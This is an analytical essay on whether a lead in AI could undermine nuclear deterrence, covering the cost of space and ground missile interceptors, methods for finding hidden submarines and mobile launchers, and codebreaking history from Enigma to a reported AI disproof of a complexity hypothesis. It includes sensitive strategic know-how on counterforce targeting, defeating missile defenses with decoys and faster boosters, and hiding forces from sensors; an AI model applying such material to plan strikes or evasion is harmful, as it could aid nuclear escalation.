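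CBO priced an illustrative design because the Pentagon has published few details of its own. The Pentagon's estimate is about $185 billion over ten years. Leaving out the space interceptors would narrow the gap by bringing CBO's total down to $448 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has kept that option open, telling Congress that if the boost-phase interceptors aren't affordable, "we will not go into production" (Defense One, 2026).

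### Could automated engineering reverse the cost?

All these estimates assume that people do the engineering. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that cost and production volume have limited missile defense more than physics has, and that AI could cut the price of an interceptor by roughly a factor of ten or more by the mid-2030s. Pimpale also wrote the June 2026 AI Frontiers article in which a $100,000 interceptor stops a $1 million missile.

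He reasons that aerospace is largely office work. AI Frontiers examines the accounts of the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, sales and administration 21 to 22 percent, and building and launching rockets the other 31 to 51 percent. Even if AI eliminated the first two, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require removing between two thirds and four fifths of the cost of building and launching, which includes materials, bought-in parts and technicians' work.

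Some of the savings credited to AI may also be counted as savings from mass production. Design is a large share of these companies' costs because they build few rockets. Spread over 100,000 interceptors, design costs would add little to the price of each one, whether people or AI did the work. Pimpale gives the example of the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He says this is partly because manufacturers sell too few to spread the cost of development and testing. Mass production would lower that price with or without AI.

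Pimpale expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million. He thinks a company like SpaceX could already build one for a quarter of the current price without AI. That is plausible, but a rival without an AI lead could make the same saving. So far, American interceptors have become more expensive, and the next one will cost more than half a billion dollars each, including development. Each interceptor also needs a silo, which costs about $21 million, mostly for concrete and manual labor. Pimpale accepts that AI would do little to lower that cost and suggests that several interceptors share a silo.

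His plan for space is to launch 100,000 one-tonne interceptors. He assumes that reusable rockets cut launch prices to $100 per kilogram and that AI and mass production cut the price of each interceptor to $100,000, about what one star tracker can cost now. Building and launching them all would then cost $20 billion. The table compares his figures with three others. The last column shows what the defender would have to spend to counter one more solid-fuel missile in a simultaneous launch, at 1,600 interceptors per missile.

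| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one interceptor in orbit | Cost of 100,000 | Cost to counter one more missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's assumptions | $0.2 million | $20 billion | $320 million |
| Present launch price, plus the 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles adjusted for inflation | $2.5–3.1 million | $250–310 billion | $4–5 billion |
| Price per tonne of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, launch included | About $3 million | About $300 billion | About $5 billion |
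| CBO's 20-year cost, divided by 7,800 interceptors | About $95 million | $9.5 trillion | About $150 billion |

The last row starts from CBO's estimate of about $743 billion for the space interceptors, reported in ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*. That sum includes development, operation and replacements for 20 years, so it should be higher than the rest. Pimpale's calculation leaves out replacements, which is a large omission. If interceptors in low orbit lasted five years, he would have to buy four sets to cover the same period.

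The Starlink figure is probably the fairest guide to what mass production can achieve, since SpaceX has built and launched thousands of satellites. At that price, 100,000 interceptors would cost about $300 billion. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defense, so it could afford them over several years.

The cost-exchange ratio is a more serious problem. The American Physical Society puts the price of one more ICBM at about $20 million. Even on Pimpale's assumptions, the defender would have to spend sixteen times that much to counter it. To break even, the defender would need interceptors that cost no more than $12,500 each, including launch, but at his launch price it costs $100,000 to put one tonne in orbit. His ten-to-one example compares one interceptor with one missile and leaves out the other 1,599 interceptors, which would be over other parts of the world at the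 time.

The remaining step is to build the system quickly, and Pimpale allows three to five years for construction. To build 100,000 interceptors in four years, factories would have to finish nearly 70 a day, and a rocket that carries 100 tonnes would have to fly about five times a week. He calls production the largest technical uncertainty, because much of the knowledge it requires is the unwritten know-how of experienced workers.

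His case is stronger for ground-based interceptors, which don't orbit out of range of the missiles. He proposes putting tens of light kill vehicles on each interceptor. If a $3 million interceptor in a $21 million silo carried 20, each kill vehicle would cost $1.2 million, and four shots at a warhead would cost $4.8 million. An attacker that put four warheads on a $20 million missile would spend $5 million per warhead. Costs would be about even, but the attacker could add decoy balloons. Each convincing balloon would cost the attacker almost nothing and force the defender to spend another $4.8 million.

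### What AI could improve and what physics fixes

Better research would therefore help most with telling warheads from decoys. Present kill vehicles see the objects ahead as points of light for about a minute, and can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds. They can make little use of what radars and satellites detect in the meantime. An AI could combine these observations and pick out small differences, for example in how an object wobbles or how fast it cools.

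An algorithm can tell a warhead from a decoy only if the two give different signals to at least one sensor. An attacker can put the real warhead in a balloon and warm the empty balloons to match it. It can also make every object look different, so that no single one stands out. The defender is unlikely to have examples of the enemy's decoys to learn from, especially since an attacker can test some of them on the ground, out of sight.

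A laser could make light decoys move differently from warheads by pushing on both. A strong pulse vaporizes a thin layer of an object's surface, and the escaping vapor gives the object a small kick. The change in speed equals the push divided by the mass, so a push that changes a one-kilogram balloon's speed by one meter per second changes a 300-kilogram warhead's speed by about three millimeters per second. Pimpale considers this the best use of lasers because it takes less energy than destroying a warhead. Attackers could respond with heavier decoys, but those would leave less weight for warheads, which is a gain for the defender.

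The laser still has to deliver enough energy to the target. A beam of ordinary infrared light from a mirror one meter wide spreads to more than two meters at a distance of 1,000 km, and better software can't make it narrower. The Missile Defense Agency had a program to use lasers on drones to track and identify objects, but the Pentagon requested no money for it in the 2022 budget.

Destroying a missile in the boost phase takes far more power. The American Physical Society estimates that a 3-megawatt beam would have to stay on the missile for 5 to 20 seconds, and that its range against a solid-fuel missile would be up to 300 km. The strongest solid-state laser Pimpale mentions, from 2023, produces a tenth of that power. The society expects no such weapon within fifteen years. This forecast assumes that engineering advances at its ordinary pace. A large research speed-up could prove it wrong,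 but faster research wouldn't change the size of the Earth or how long a missile burns.

If AI cut the time for detection and planning from 45 seconds to 35, the interceptor could fly about 40 km further, and the defender would need about a sixth fewer interceptors. Letting the system fire without waiting for a person would reduce the number much more, since a 30-second pause for a human decision raises it from 1,600 to 3,600. But interceptors aimed at North Korean missiles would often have to meet them over China, and those that missed would come down there or in Russia, so firing on a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

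### How an attacker would respond

The attacker can anticipate much of this, and its simplest response is to build more missiles. In the late 1950s, American planners expected to face a few dozen Soviet ICBMs and thought a nationwide defense was feasible. By the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union had hundreds. The United States gradually reduced its plans until they covered only missile silos. One site opened in North Dakota in 1975, and Congress voted to defund it the same year.

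An attacker could also counter interceptors with faster-burning boosters. If the Hwasong-18's engines stopped a minute sooner, an interceptor's reach would shrink from 400 km to about 160 km, and the defender would need roughly 10,000 interceptors for each missile instead of 1,600. According to Pimpale, some Soviet designs from the Cold War were meant to finish burning before they left the atmosphere. The attacker would have to develop and flight-test such boosters, and its missiles may have to carry a lighter load.

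An attacker could also target the defense itself. Only a few satellites are within reach of the launch site at any moment, so the attacker wouldn't have to destroy thousands. It could shoot those few down, or launch cheap decoy rockets to draw their fire, and send the real missiles in the following three minutes. Ground radars are few and easy to find. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would blind some of them without hitting anything. One megaton set off at an altitude of 400 km would leave a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km wide that radars would have trouble seeing through.

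Finally, nuclear weapons can arrive by other routes. Russia has announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, neither of which would pass through space. It also has hypersonic gliders, which maneuver in the upper atmosphere where midcourse interceptors can't reach them. But a glider starts its flight on an ordinary booster, so space interceptors could still attack it early. Gliders are also heavy, so Russia's largest new missile can carry only three of them, compared with sixteen ordinary warheads. A defense that pushed Russia to replace ordinary warheads with gliders would therefore reduce the number of weapons each missile could carry, but it would leave the defender far from safe.

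### Defense after a first strike

Pimpale agrees that no shield is likely to stop an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal. He instead envisions a country destroying most of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, then using the shield against whatever survived, perhaps a few dozen missiles. Stopping those would be much easier. If the strike destroyed 970 of 1,000 warheads, three shots with p = 0.9 at each of the remaining 30 would give a 97 percent chance that none got through.

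The American Physical Society's figures also support Pimpale's case in one respect. A missed submarine could carry 10 to 20 missiles and would fire about one a minute. Since new interceptors arrive overhead every 200 seconds, the defense would face only three or four missiles at a time. If those missiles burned about as long as a Hwasong-18, stopping them would take between 6,400 and 14,400 interceptors. Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would then allow several shots at each missile, if the submarine fired from latitudes the interceptors covered.

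A single flaw could still make every interceptor fail. If there is a 5 percent chance that the system can't recognize the enemy's warheads at all, the chance of a perfect defense falls from 97 to 92 percent. In most of the other 8 percent of cases, all 30 warheads arrive. A government would have to accept that risk based on tests against its own imitations of the enemy's missiles, and it would learn whether the imitations were accurate only after it had started a nuclear war. It would also have to find nearly all the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers first.

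The rival would have years to prepare, because nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale acknowledges this and relies on the leader's AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce it. But the rival's cheapest countermeasures need no advanced research. It can keep more submarines at sea, disperse its launchers, and put more warheads on the missiles it expects to survive.

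Even today's defenses may be having this effect. China had 112 mobile ICBMs in 2023. The United States has planned for dozens of ships able to carry hundreds of interceptors, which is more than the number of Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. Those interceptors are unproven against ICBMs in realistic conditions, but Chinese planners have to consider how well they might work in ten or twenty years. China has been building several hundred new missile silos, and the American Physical Society thinks one purpose could be to make a disarming strike harder.

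## Could new sensors find hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missiles?

A missile shield is most likely to work against the few missiles left after a surprise attack, so the attacker would first have to find nearly all of its rival's second-strike force. Silos, airfields, ports and garrisons have known locations, so the attacker would only have to search for missiles on submarines at sea and on trucks that have left their garrisons. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, which leaves only a handful of submarines to locate.

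Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough AI lead could build sensors in two to four years that would find hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missiles. But Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that hidden forces will probably survive, though they allowed that very fast AI progress could change that.

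### Detecting, tracking and destroying

An attacker detects a submarine when a sensor picks up some sign of it. Tracking the submarine means knowing its position continuously from then on, and destroying it requires a weapon that arrives before the position is out of date. If an aircraft detects a submarine moving at 5 knots (9.3 km/h) and then loses contact, a day later the submarine could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 222 km. That circle covers about 155,000 square km, roughly the size of the state of Georgia.

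According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern missile submarine within 2.25 miles (3.6 km), so each charge covers about 41 square km.

| Time since contact | Farthest the submarine could be | Area it could be in | Fewest warheads to cover the area, with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.5 km | 7 square km | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 4.6 km | 67 square km | 2 |
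| 1 hour | 9.3 km | 270 square km | 7 |
| 24 hours | 222 km | 155,000 square km | 3,800 |

Attacking a submarine whose last known position is a day old would take roughly the entire US nuclear stockpile, while one warhead is enough if the position is ten minutes old. AI Frontiers estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 km in ten minutes. The attacker therefore needs to either track every submarine continuously or detect them all just before firing.

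### Hundreds of false contacts

A sensor that searches the whole ocean must also rarely mistake other things for submarines. Suppose it divides the sea into one-square-kilometer cells and makes a false detection in one cell per million. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometers, so each sweep produces about 360 false contacts. If the rival has five submarines at sea and the sensor finds them all, only 1.4 percent of the contacts are real. Analysts would have to dismiss more than 8,600 false contacts a day if the sensor made a sweep every hour.

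Requiring a stronger signal would reduce the false contacts, but the sensor would miss more submarines. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) argues that better signal processing can't remove this trade-off, because noise and the way sound travels in the ocean keep fluctuating.

Combining sensors helps a great deal if they make different mistakes. A second sensor that rejected 99 percent of the false contacts would leave about four per sweep. But it would have to search the same place before the submarine moved on, and it would miss some real submarines too. If each sensor has a 90 percent chance of detecting a given submarine, both detect it 81 percent of the time, and both detect all five only 35 percent of the time.

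An attacker who knows roughly where to look gets fewer false contacts. Stefanick says China is thought to keep its missile submarines in nearby waters, including the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square km, so the same sensor would produce only three or four false contacts per sweep of it. But the attacker would have to operate its sensors within reach of Chinese ships and aircraft.

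### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other radio waves, so navies have mainly searched for submarines with sound. Sound travels fast in the warm water near the surface and slows in the colder water below. Farther down, rising pressure speeds it up again. Sound waves bend toward the depth where they travel slowest, so some stay trapped around that depth and can travel hundreds of miles.

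*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the US Navy used this effect against Soviet missile submarines. In the late 1960s and 1970s, most of those submarines had short-range missiles and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to get within range of American cities. SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones, detected them and gave their rough positions, which aircraft and attack submarines then searched. An American submarine might follow its target for the whole patrol, and if it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were trailing.

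According to *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, this tracking depended on Soviet submarines staying relatively noisy and patrolling in the open sea, and on the Soviets never realizing how often the Americans were following them.

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, was one of the spies who helped end Soviet ignorance. He gave Moscow highly classified submarine material. According to the USS Nautilus submarine museum's website, the Soviets used his information and other intelligence to restructure their naval war plans. American officials learned of the change through their own secret sources and had to rewrite the US war plan.

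Moscow could also have learned much from public statements. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from official American statements since 1970 that Soviet missile submarines were targets.

The Soviet Union built quieter submarines and kept its missile submarines in defended waters near home, known as bastions. Spying was only one reason for the move, which longer-range missiles had made possible. Most of these waters were too shallow for sound to travel as far as it did in the Atlantic. The Americans responded by towing microphone arrays behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet as claiming that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

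The commander's claim covers only part of the Soviet fleet, and nobody tested it in war. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any point, but their history shows that outside experts can badly underestimate secret intelligence. In the 1950s, most strategists at RAND thought the United States couldn't find Soviet air bases. Meanwhile, American intelligence was interviewing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including former prisoners of war, and using their accounts to choose targets.

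The American advantage has probably shrunk since then. Pimpale quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines at the start of a crisis. Pimpale also notes that analysts consider these submarines noisier than Russian ones. Stefanick reports that the distance at which any submarine can be heard appears to be falling, and that some submarines are so quiet that they have collided under water.

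Navies increasingly use active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. This can find a silent submarine, but it reveals the searching ship, and coatings on the submarine's hull absorb some of the sound. Pimpale puts the range at roughly 50 to 100 km. Even at 100 km, covering all the oceans at once would take more than 11,000 ships.

### Magnetism, wakes, light and neutrinos

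A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so an instrument must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. Ordinary instruments can detect a submarine from a few hundred meters away. Pimpale says Chinese researchers developed a superconducting detector in 2017 that could find one from 6 km away. Covering the oceans would still take about 3.2 million detectors with that range.

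Researchers continue to develop smaller instruments that drones can carry. In 2025, a Chinese team reported a sea trial of an atomic magnetometer hung from a drone on a 20-meter cable to keep it away from the motors' magnetic noise. The trial mapped the magnetic field over a small patch of water. Mapping at this scale is useful for local searches, but it falls far short of what is needed to find a submarine whose position is unknown.

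A moving submarine also disturbs the water. Under some conditions, its wake reaches the surface, where a satellite with synthetic aperture radar might detect it. This kind of radar combines the echoes it collects along its path to make an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It works at night and through clouds, but it images only the surface. A submarine can reduce its wake by slowing down and going deeper, and radar can't detect the wake under sea ice.

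Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light, could detect a submarine even when it isn't moving. Pimpale gives a depth limit of about 200 meters and says China is working on a satellite system that would reach 500 meters. If clear water removes 3 percent of the light per meter, that system would have to detect echoes about 90 million times weaker than those from 200 meters. Better software could recover some faint echoes, but only if enough light returned to the satellite.

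Clouds also block lidar, and they cover about 70 percent of the oceans at any moment. Pimpale replies that an attacker could wait for a clear day. But if five submarines are far apart and each has a 30 percent chance of clear sky, all five are under clear sky only 0.24 percent of the time. The wait might be shorter for submarines in a bastion, because submarines in the same sea share much of their weather.

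Pimpale's most speculative idea is to find submarines by detecting neutrinos, nearly massless particles that reactors emit and no shielding can stop. He estimates that a submarine's reactor may produce 10¹⁸ neutrinos a second. A 1972 CIA study dismissed the idea because almost all neutrinos pass through a detector undetected. He is more hopeful because a recent experiment detected reactor neutrinos with only 3 kg of material.

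That experiment, called CONUS+ and published in 2025, recorded about 395 neutrinos in 119 days at a Swiss nuclear power plant. The detector was only 21 meters from the center of a reactor far more powerful than a submarine's. By Pimpale's figure for a submarine, the same detector at a distance of 1 km would take more than a thousand years to register one neutrino. He also suggests a quantum effect that could make detectors vastly smaller, but says nobody knows whether it is physically possible.

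### What faster research would change

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better sensors are making nuclear weapons harder to hide, and that more accurate missiles are making them harder to protect in structures such as concrete silos. By the usual formula for blast damage to a silo, halving a missile's average miss distance is as effective as making its warhead eight times more powerful. Lieber and Press conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

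Accurate weapons can't make up for not knowing where a submarine is. Pimpale writes that Lieber and Press expect better sonar, data analysis and underwater drones to favor the hunter but don't examine these technologies in depth. Stefanick examines several of them and expects the defender to benefit more over the next twenty years. He thinks new sensors will be easier to use near home, to protect one's own submarines, than across distant oceans, to find another country's.

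His forecast assumes that sensor technology will advance at about the same pace in the United States, China and Russia. A country with a large AI lead could advance faster than the others. Pruet and colleagues imagine a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing, which would bring a century of progress before the last Columbia-class submarine deploys. They note that no military organization has experienced such a pace. They don't say which sensor would find the submarines.

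If the sensitivity of magnetic detectors doubled every ten years at the old pace, a century of progress would multiply it by about 1,000. Because of the cube law, range would grow only tenfold, from 6 km to 60 km. The number of detectors needed to cover the oceans would fall from 3.2 million to about 32,000, which a rich country could probably afford if it made them cheaply. But a more sensitive instrument also picks up more interference from waves, rocks and solar activity, so the real gain could be much smaller. Submarine designers would also have time to respond if they had access to similar research.

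### Pimpale's network

Since no single sensor is enough, Pimpale proposes using several together. Satellites with radar and lidar would search the oceans. Underwater drones would follow the submarines the satellites found, and software would combine data from both with sonar and other intelligence. He thinks AI would help most with combining the data and making the drones autonomous.

Pimpale expects a new submarine to take five to seven years even with very advanced AI, while a new satellite might take only a year or two. If he is right, a country that discovered a flaw in its submarines couldn't replace them before the network was ready, though it could still change where and how they patrol.

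Drones are the weakest part of the plan. A submarine that patrols for seventy days at 5 knots covers more than 15,000 km, and a drone has to keep up with it. Moving through water twice as fast takes about eight times as much power, so if the submarine speeds up, the drone following it could quickly drain its batteries. Diesel engines would let a drone run longer, but they are noisy. Pimpale suggests small nuclear power sources, which would take a year or more to develop. Small drones also have less room for sensors, and the sensors sit close to the noisy motor.

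A drone that follows a submarine also has to report the submarine's position without being detected. The submarine's crew could lead the drone past friendly ships or underwater microphones, a practice the Soviets called "delousing." Winter-Levy adds that Russia and China can protect their submarines with underwater sensor networks near home, where an attacker's sensors would be vulnerable to sabotage.

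Crewed attack submarines are better at tracking, but there are few of them. By Stefanick's count, the US Navy had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 at the end of the 2022 fiscal year. If keeping one on station takes three, because of repairs and travel, following ten enemy submarines would take thirty and leave twenty for all other tasks in a war.

Building the network would also alert the rival, especially if it included lidar satellites with little other use. Pimpale suggests secretly using Starlink satellites to pick up radar echoes. The satellites lack powerful radar transmitters, so a later version or another source would have to send the radar pulses, which would also reach the rival's receivers. New software for existing sensors would be much easier to hide, and Winter-Levy accepts that a rival might not notice a sudden improvement in how the United States analyzes intelligence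 it already collects.

### Missiles on trucks

A truck-mounted missile launcher is easier to find than a submarine because radar can detect it directly. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar already image trucks, and better signal processing now lets them track moving vehicles. Pimpale says such satellites pass over a given region about every thirty minutes, so a launcher can wait in a shelter until one has passed, then drive to the next shelter. The United States plans to begin launching satellites in 2028 for a constellation that could eventually provide continuous coverage, which would leave launchers no gap between passes in which to move undetected.

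Identification would still be a problem. Suppose a country has a million large trucks on the road, and the software mistakes one in 10,000 for a launcher. That produces 100 false launchers, about as many as the 112 mobile ICBMs China had in 2023. AI could reduce the errors by comparing the vehicles' sizes, routes and escorts. China displays its launchers in parades, so analysts have plenty of images to train a model on.

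The 1991 Gulf War suggests that mobile missiles are hard to find and destroy. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missile forces, but a later US Air Force study could not confirm the destruction of a single mobile launcher. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but Russia and China have stronger air defenses and far more territory than Iraq had.

Thomas MacDonald's 2025 study *Tracking Mobile Missiles*, which both Pimpale and Lalwani cite, examines several ways to hide launchers. Mountains block radar beams that come in from the side, though satellites at different angles can fill some of the gaps. Fine metal netting over a road blocks radar the way the mesh in a microwave oven's door keeps microwaves in. The defender can also jam radar or drive decoy launchers around. Most of these measures are cheap and old-fashioned, and Pimpale thinks a country could put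 them in place within months.

He then sets out how the attacker might respond. Cameras can see through the netting in clear daylight, so the defender covers it with cloth. A satellite with a laser might detect exhaust gas leaking from the tunnel, so the defender switches off the engines, seals the tunnel, or runs other trucks inside it. No laser can yet spot one truck's exhaust from orbit. Hidden ground sensors and stolen dashcam footage might provide occasional sightings.

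Pimpale argues that the defender would still be worse off, because a cheap mobile force would become an expensive network of fixed shelters. He compares this network to American plans for basing the MX missile, which were abandoned in the 1980s. One version would have moved 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so an attacker that couldn't tell which shelters were empty would have had to aim at 23 for every missile. Despite their cost, fixed shelters can therefore protect missiles well if the defender keeps their contents hidden.

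### Destroying everything at once

A disarming strike has to succeed against every kind of target within minutes. Otherwise, the rival may respond to the loss of its submarines by dispersing or firing its land missiles, or to an attack on its silos by firing from its submarines. Suppose the rival has five submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 105 is 35 percent. Raising it to 90 percent requires a success rate of 99.9 percent per target.

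The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation against the real targets. Showing with 90 percent confidence that a method works 99.9 percent of the time would take about 2,300 successful trials in a row. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that appeared to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and whether he would start a nuclear war on that basis.

Countermeasures also make submarines and mobile missiles harder to find. A navy can play recordings of its submarines' engines through underwater loudspeakers or jam the sensors. In a crisis, the defender could send more submarines to sea and disperse its missile launchers. It could also attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage, though this would be highly provocative. Faster launchers also help, since doubling a launcher's speed on open ground quadruples the area the attacker has to search. None of these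 measures requires AI as good as the attacker's.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could advance faster than a slow defending government can respond, leaving its forces vulnerable for a time, as happened to Soviet submarines. They expect political and institutional obstacles to slow the attacker too, since it would have to test the system and change its war plans before using it.

Pimpale thinks an attacker wouldn't have to find every submarine. It could try to shoot down the surviving submarines' missiles or jam the radio signals that carry launch orders. The land-based transmitters that send these signals are large and easy to target, and he says the American aircraft that would replace them transmit with about a ninth of the power. Cutting off launch orders might not prevent retaliation, however, because British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister can leave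 instructions for retaliation if an attack destroys the government.

How many surviving weapons an attacker can accept is partly a political question. A single submarine could carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing one could mean losing many cities. Many academic deterrence theorists think that destroying 90 percent of a rival's arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. But American policy has long treated reducing the damage as worthwhile. Losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and a rival that believes the United States could limit its own losses may take American threats more seriously.

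This gives better sensors some coercive value even if they don't make a disarming strike feasible. They could also make accidents more likely, because a country that fears for its hidden forces may drive its launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers fire without orders from the capital.

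## Could a secret codebreaking advance give a decisive intelligence advantage?

Codebreaking is the strongest case for technological surprise. Unlike a network for tracking submarines, a new way to break a cipher may need only some mathematics and the computers an intelligence agency already owns. The agency also has years of recorded messages, so it can start reading as soon as the method works. Its targets see no test flight or new factory, and their messages still arrive as usual.

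Whoever reads an enemy's decrypted messages still needs forces that can act on them. The best-documented example is Ultra, the Allied reading of German ciphers in the Second World War.

### How the Allies read Enigma

German forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine that replaced each letter with another and changed the substitution at every keystroke. An operator chose three of five rotors and their order (60 ways), set each to one of 26 positions (17,576 ways), and joined ten pairs of letters on a plugboard (about 150 trillion ways). These choices multiply to more than 150 quintillion settings, the figure cited in ZME Science's *AI Would Obliterate the Enigma Code in Minutes*.

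The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the Enigma machine's rotors in December 1932, with help from documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. In July 1939, weeks before Germany invaded, the Poles gave Britain and France their methods and copies of the machine.

British codebreakers at Bletchley Park relied on cribs, words or phrases they expected a message to contain. A weather report might include the 16-letter word *Wettervorhersage* (weather forecast). Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so the codebreakers could slide the word along the encrypted text and reject any position where a letter lined up with itself. This eliminated almost half of the wrong positions. A machine called a bombe then ran through the million or so rotor settings and discarded those that would have required contradictory plugboard connections, so it didn't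 have to try the 150 trillion plugboard settings one by one.

The German navy used Enigma more carefully. Bletchley read its messages regularly only from the summer of 1941, after British sailors had seized codebooks from a U-boat and from weather ships. The Admiralty could then steer convoys around waiting submarines.

On February 1, 1942, the Atlantic U-boats switched to a machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages for more than ten months. U-boats sank over 6 million tons of shipping that year, about three times as much as in 1941. The blackout explains only part of the rise. The number of operational U-boats more than doubled that year, and in the first half many of the ships they sank were sailing alone off the American coast, where the Allies had no convoys to reroute.

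Bletchley began reading U-boat traffic again on December 13, 1942, using codebooks from U-559, which three British sailors had boarded as it sank that October. Two of them drowned retrieving the books. The books let Bletchley use short weather reports as cribs, and operators sent those reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position.

The Allies worked hard to hide their codebreaking. Before attacking supply convoys bound for North Africa, the British often sent an aircraft to fly over them, so that the crews would think it had found them. In June 1941, the Admiralty knew where German supply ships were waiting in the Atlantic and decided to spare two of them so that the losses would look less suspicious. British warships then found both by chance. German investigators reviewed Enigma's security several times but blamed the losses on spies, radar or direction finding.

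German codebreakers were also secretly reading the cipher that the Allies used for convoys. Germany used this intelligence to direct its U-boats, but the Allies decrypted the U-boats' orders, eventually realized from them that the cipher was broken, and replaced it in June 1943.

### When the decrypts paid

Ultra helped little when the Allies lacked the forces to act on it. In April 1942, the British were reading messages about Axis sailings to Libya, but bombing had crippled their base on Malta, and about 99 percent of the cargo arrived. On Crete in May 1941, the British commander had detailed warning of the German airborne assault but almost no aircraft, and he lost the island.

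In May 1943, the Allies sank 41 U-boats, and Germany withdrew its submarines from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. Decrypted messages helped, but the Allies now also had more escorts, small aircraft carriers, long-range aircraft, and radar that the U-boats couldn't detect.

The best-known estimate of Ultra's value comes from *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993). Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley and later wrote much of the official history of British intelligence, thought that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four, but that the Allies would have won without it. He reasoned that without Ultra they would have had to postpone the Normandy landings, perhaps until 1946.

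Such an estimate must assume little else would have changed. Without decrypts, the Allies might have built more escorts or moved long-range aircraft to the Atlantic sooner. The Soviet army would have kept fighting, and the United States would still have had an atomic bomb in August 1945. The historian John Keegan argued that intelligence rarely decides wars, because armed forces still have to win the battles. Even if Hinsley was right, Ultra helped a coalition with far greater resources win sooner, which is much less than a decisive advantage.

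Bletchley's staff kept their codebreaking secret for thirty years after the war, according to The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, traces the many revelations that followed to Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had bought the German documents, and the British officer F. W. Winterbotham.

### How long mathematical discoveries stayed secret

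Ultra depended on captured codebooks and careless operators as well as mathematics. Intelligence agencies have also kept purely mathematical discoveries secret, sometimes for years.

| Discovery | Secret discovery | Open publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of public-key cryptography | 1970, James Ellis at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | 1976 | About 6 years |
| Public-key encryption based on factoring | 1973, Clifford Cocks at GCHQ | 1977 | About 4 years |
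| Agreeing on a secret key over an open line | 1974, Malcolm Williamson at GCHQ | 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 at IBM, and earlier at the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 1990 | At least 16 years |

Public-key cryptography lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. GCHQ discovered it several years before others did, but made little use of it and acknowledged the discovery only in 1997, so the lead brought Britain little advantage.

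Differential cryptanalysis compares how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form, which can reveal the key. IBM found the technique while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. The designers strengthened DES against the technique. Codebreakers who knew it could have used it on weaker ciphers elsewhere, but how often the NSA did so is not public.

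These leads date from a time when few people outside government studied ciphers. A recent case suggests that secret leads in AI-driven mathematics could be much shorter. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption from 1999 about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the two models produced nearly identical proofs on the same day. OpenAI published its proof ten days later, after software had checked it but before independent experts had validated it, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

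If either company had kept its proof secret, it would have had no lead over the other. The companies reported the dates themselves, and one coincidence doesn't establish a pattern. But laboratories that train similar models on the same literature may well find the same things. Within weeks, Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, had used ChatGPT to derive a theoretical attack, based partly on the result, against some newer ciphers. Smart does not claim a practical attack.

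### What modern ciphers rest on

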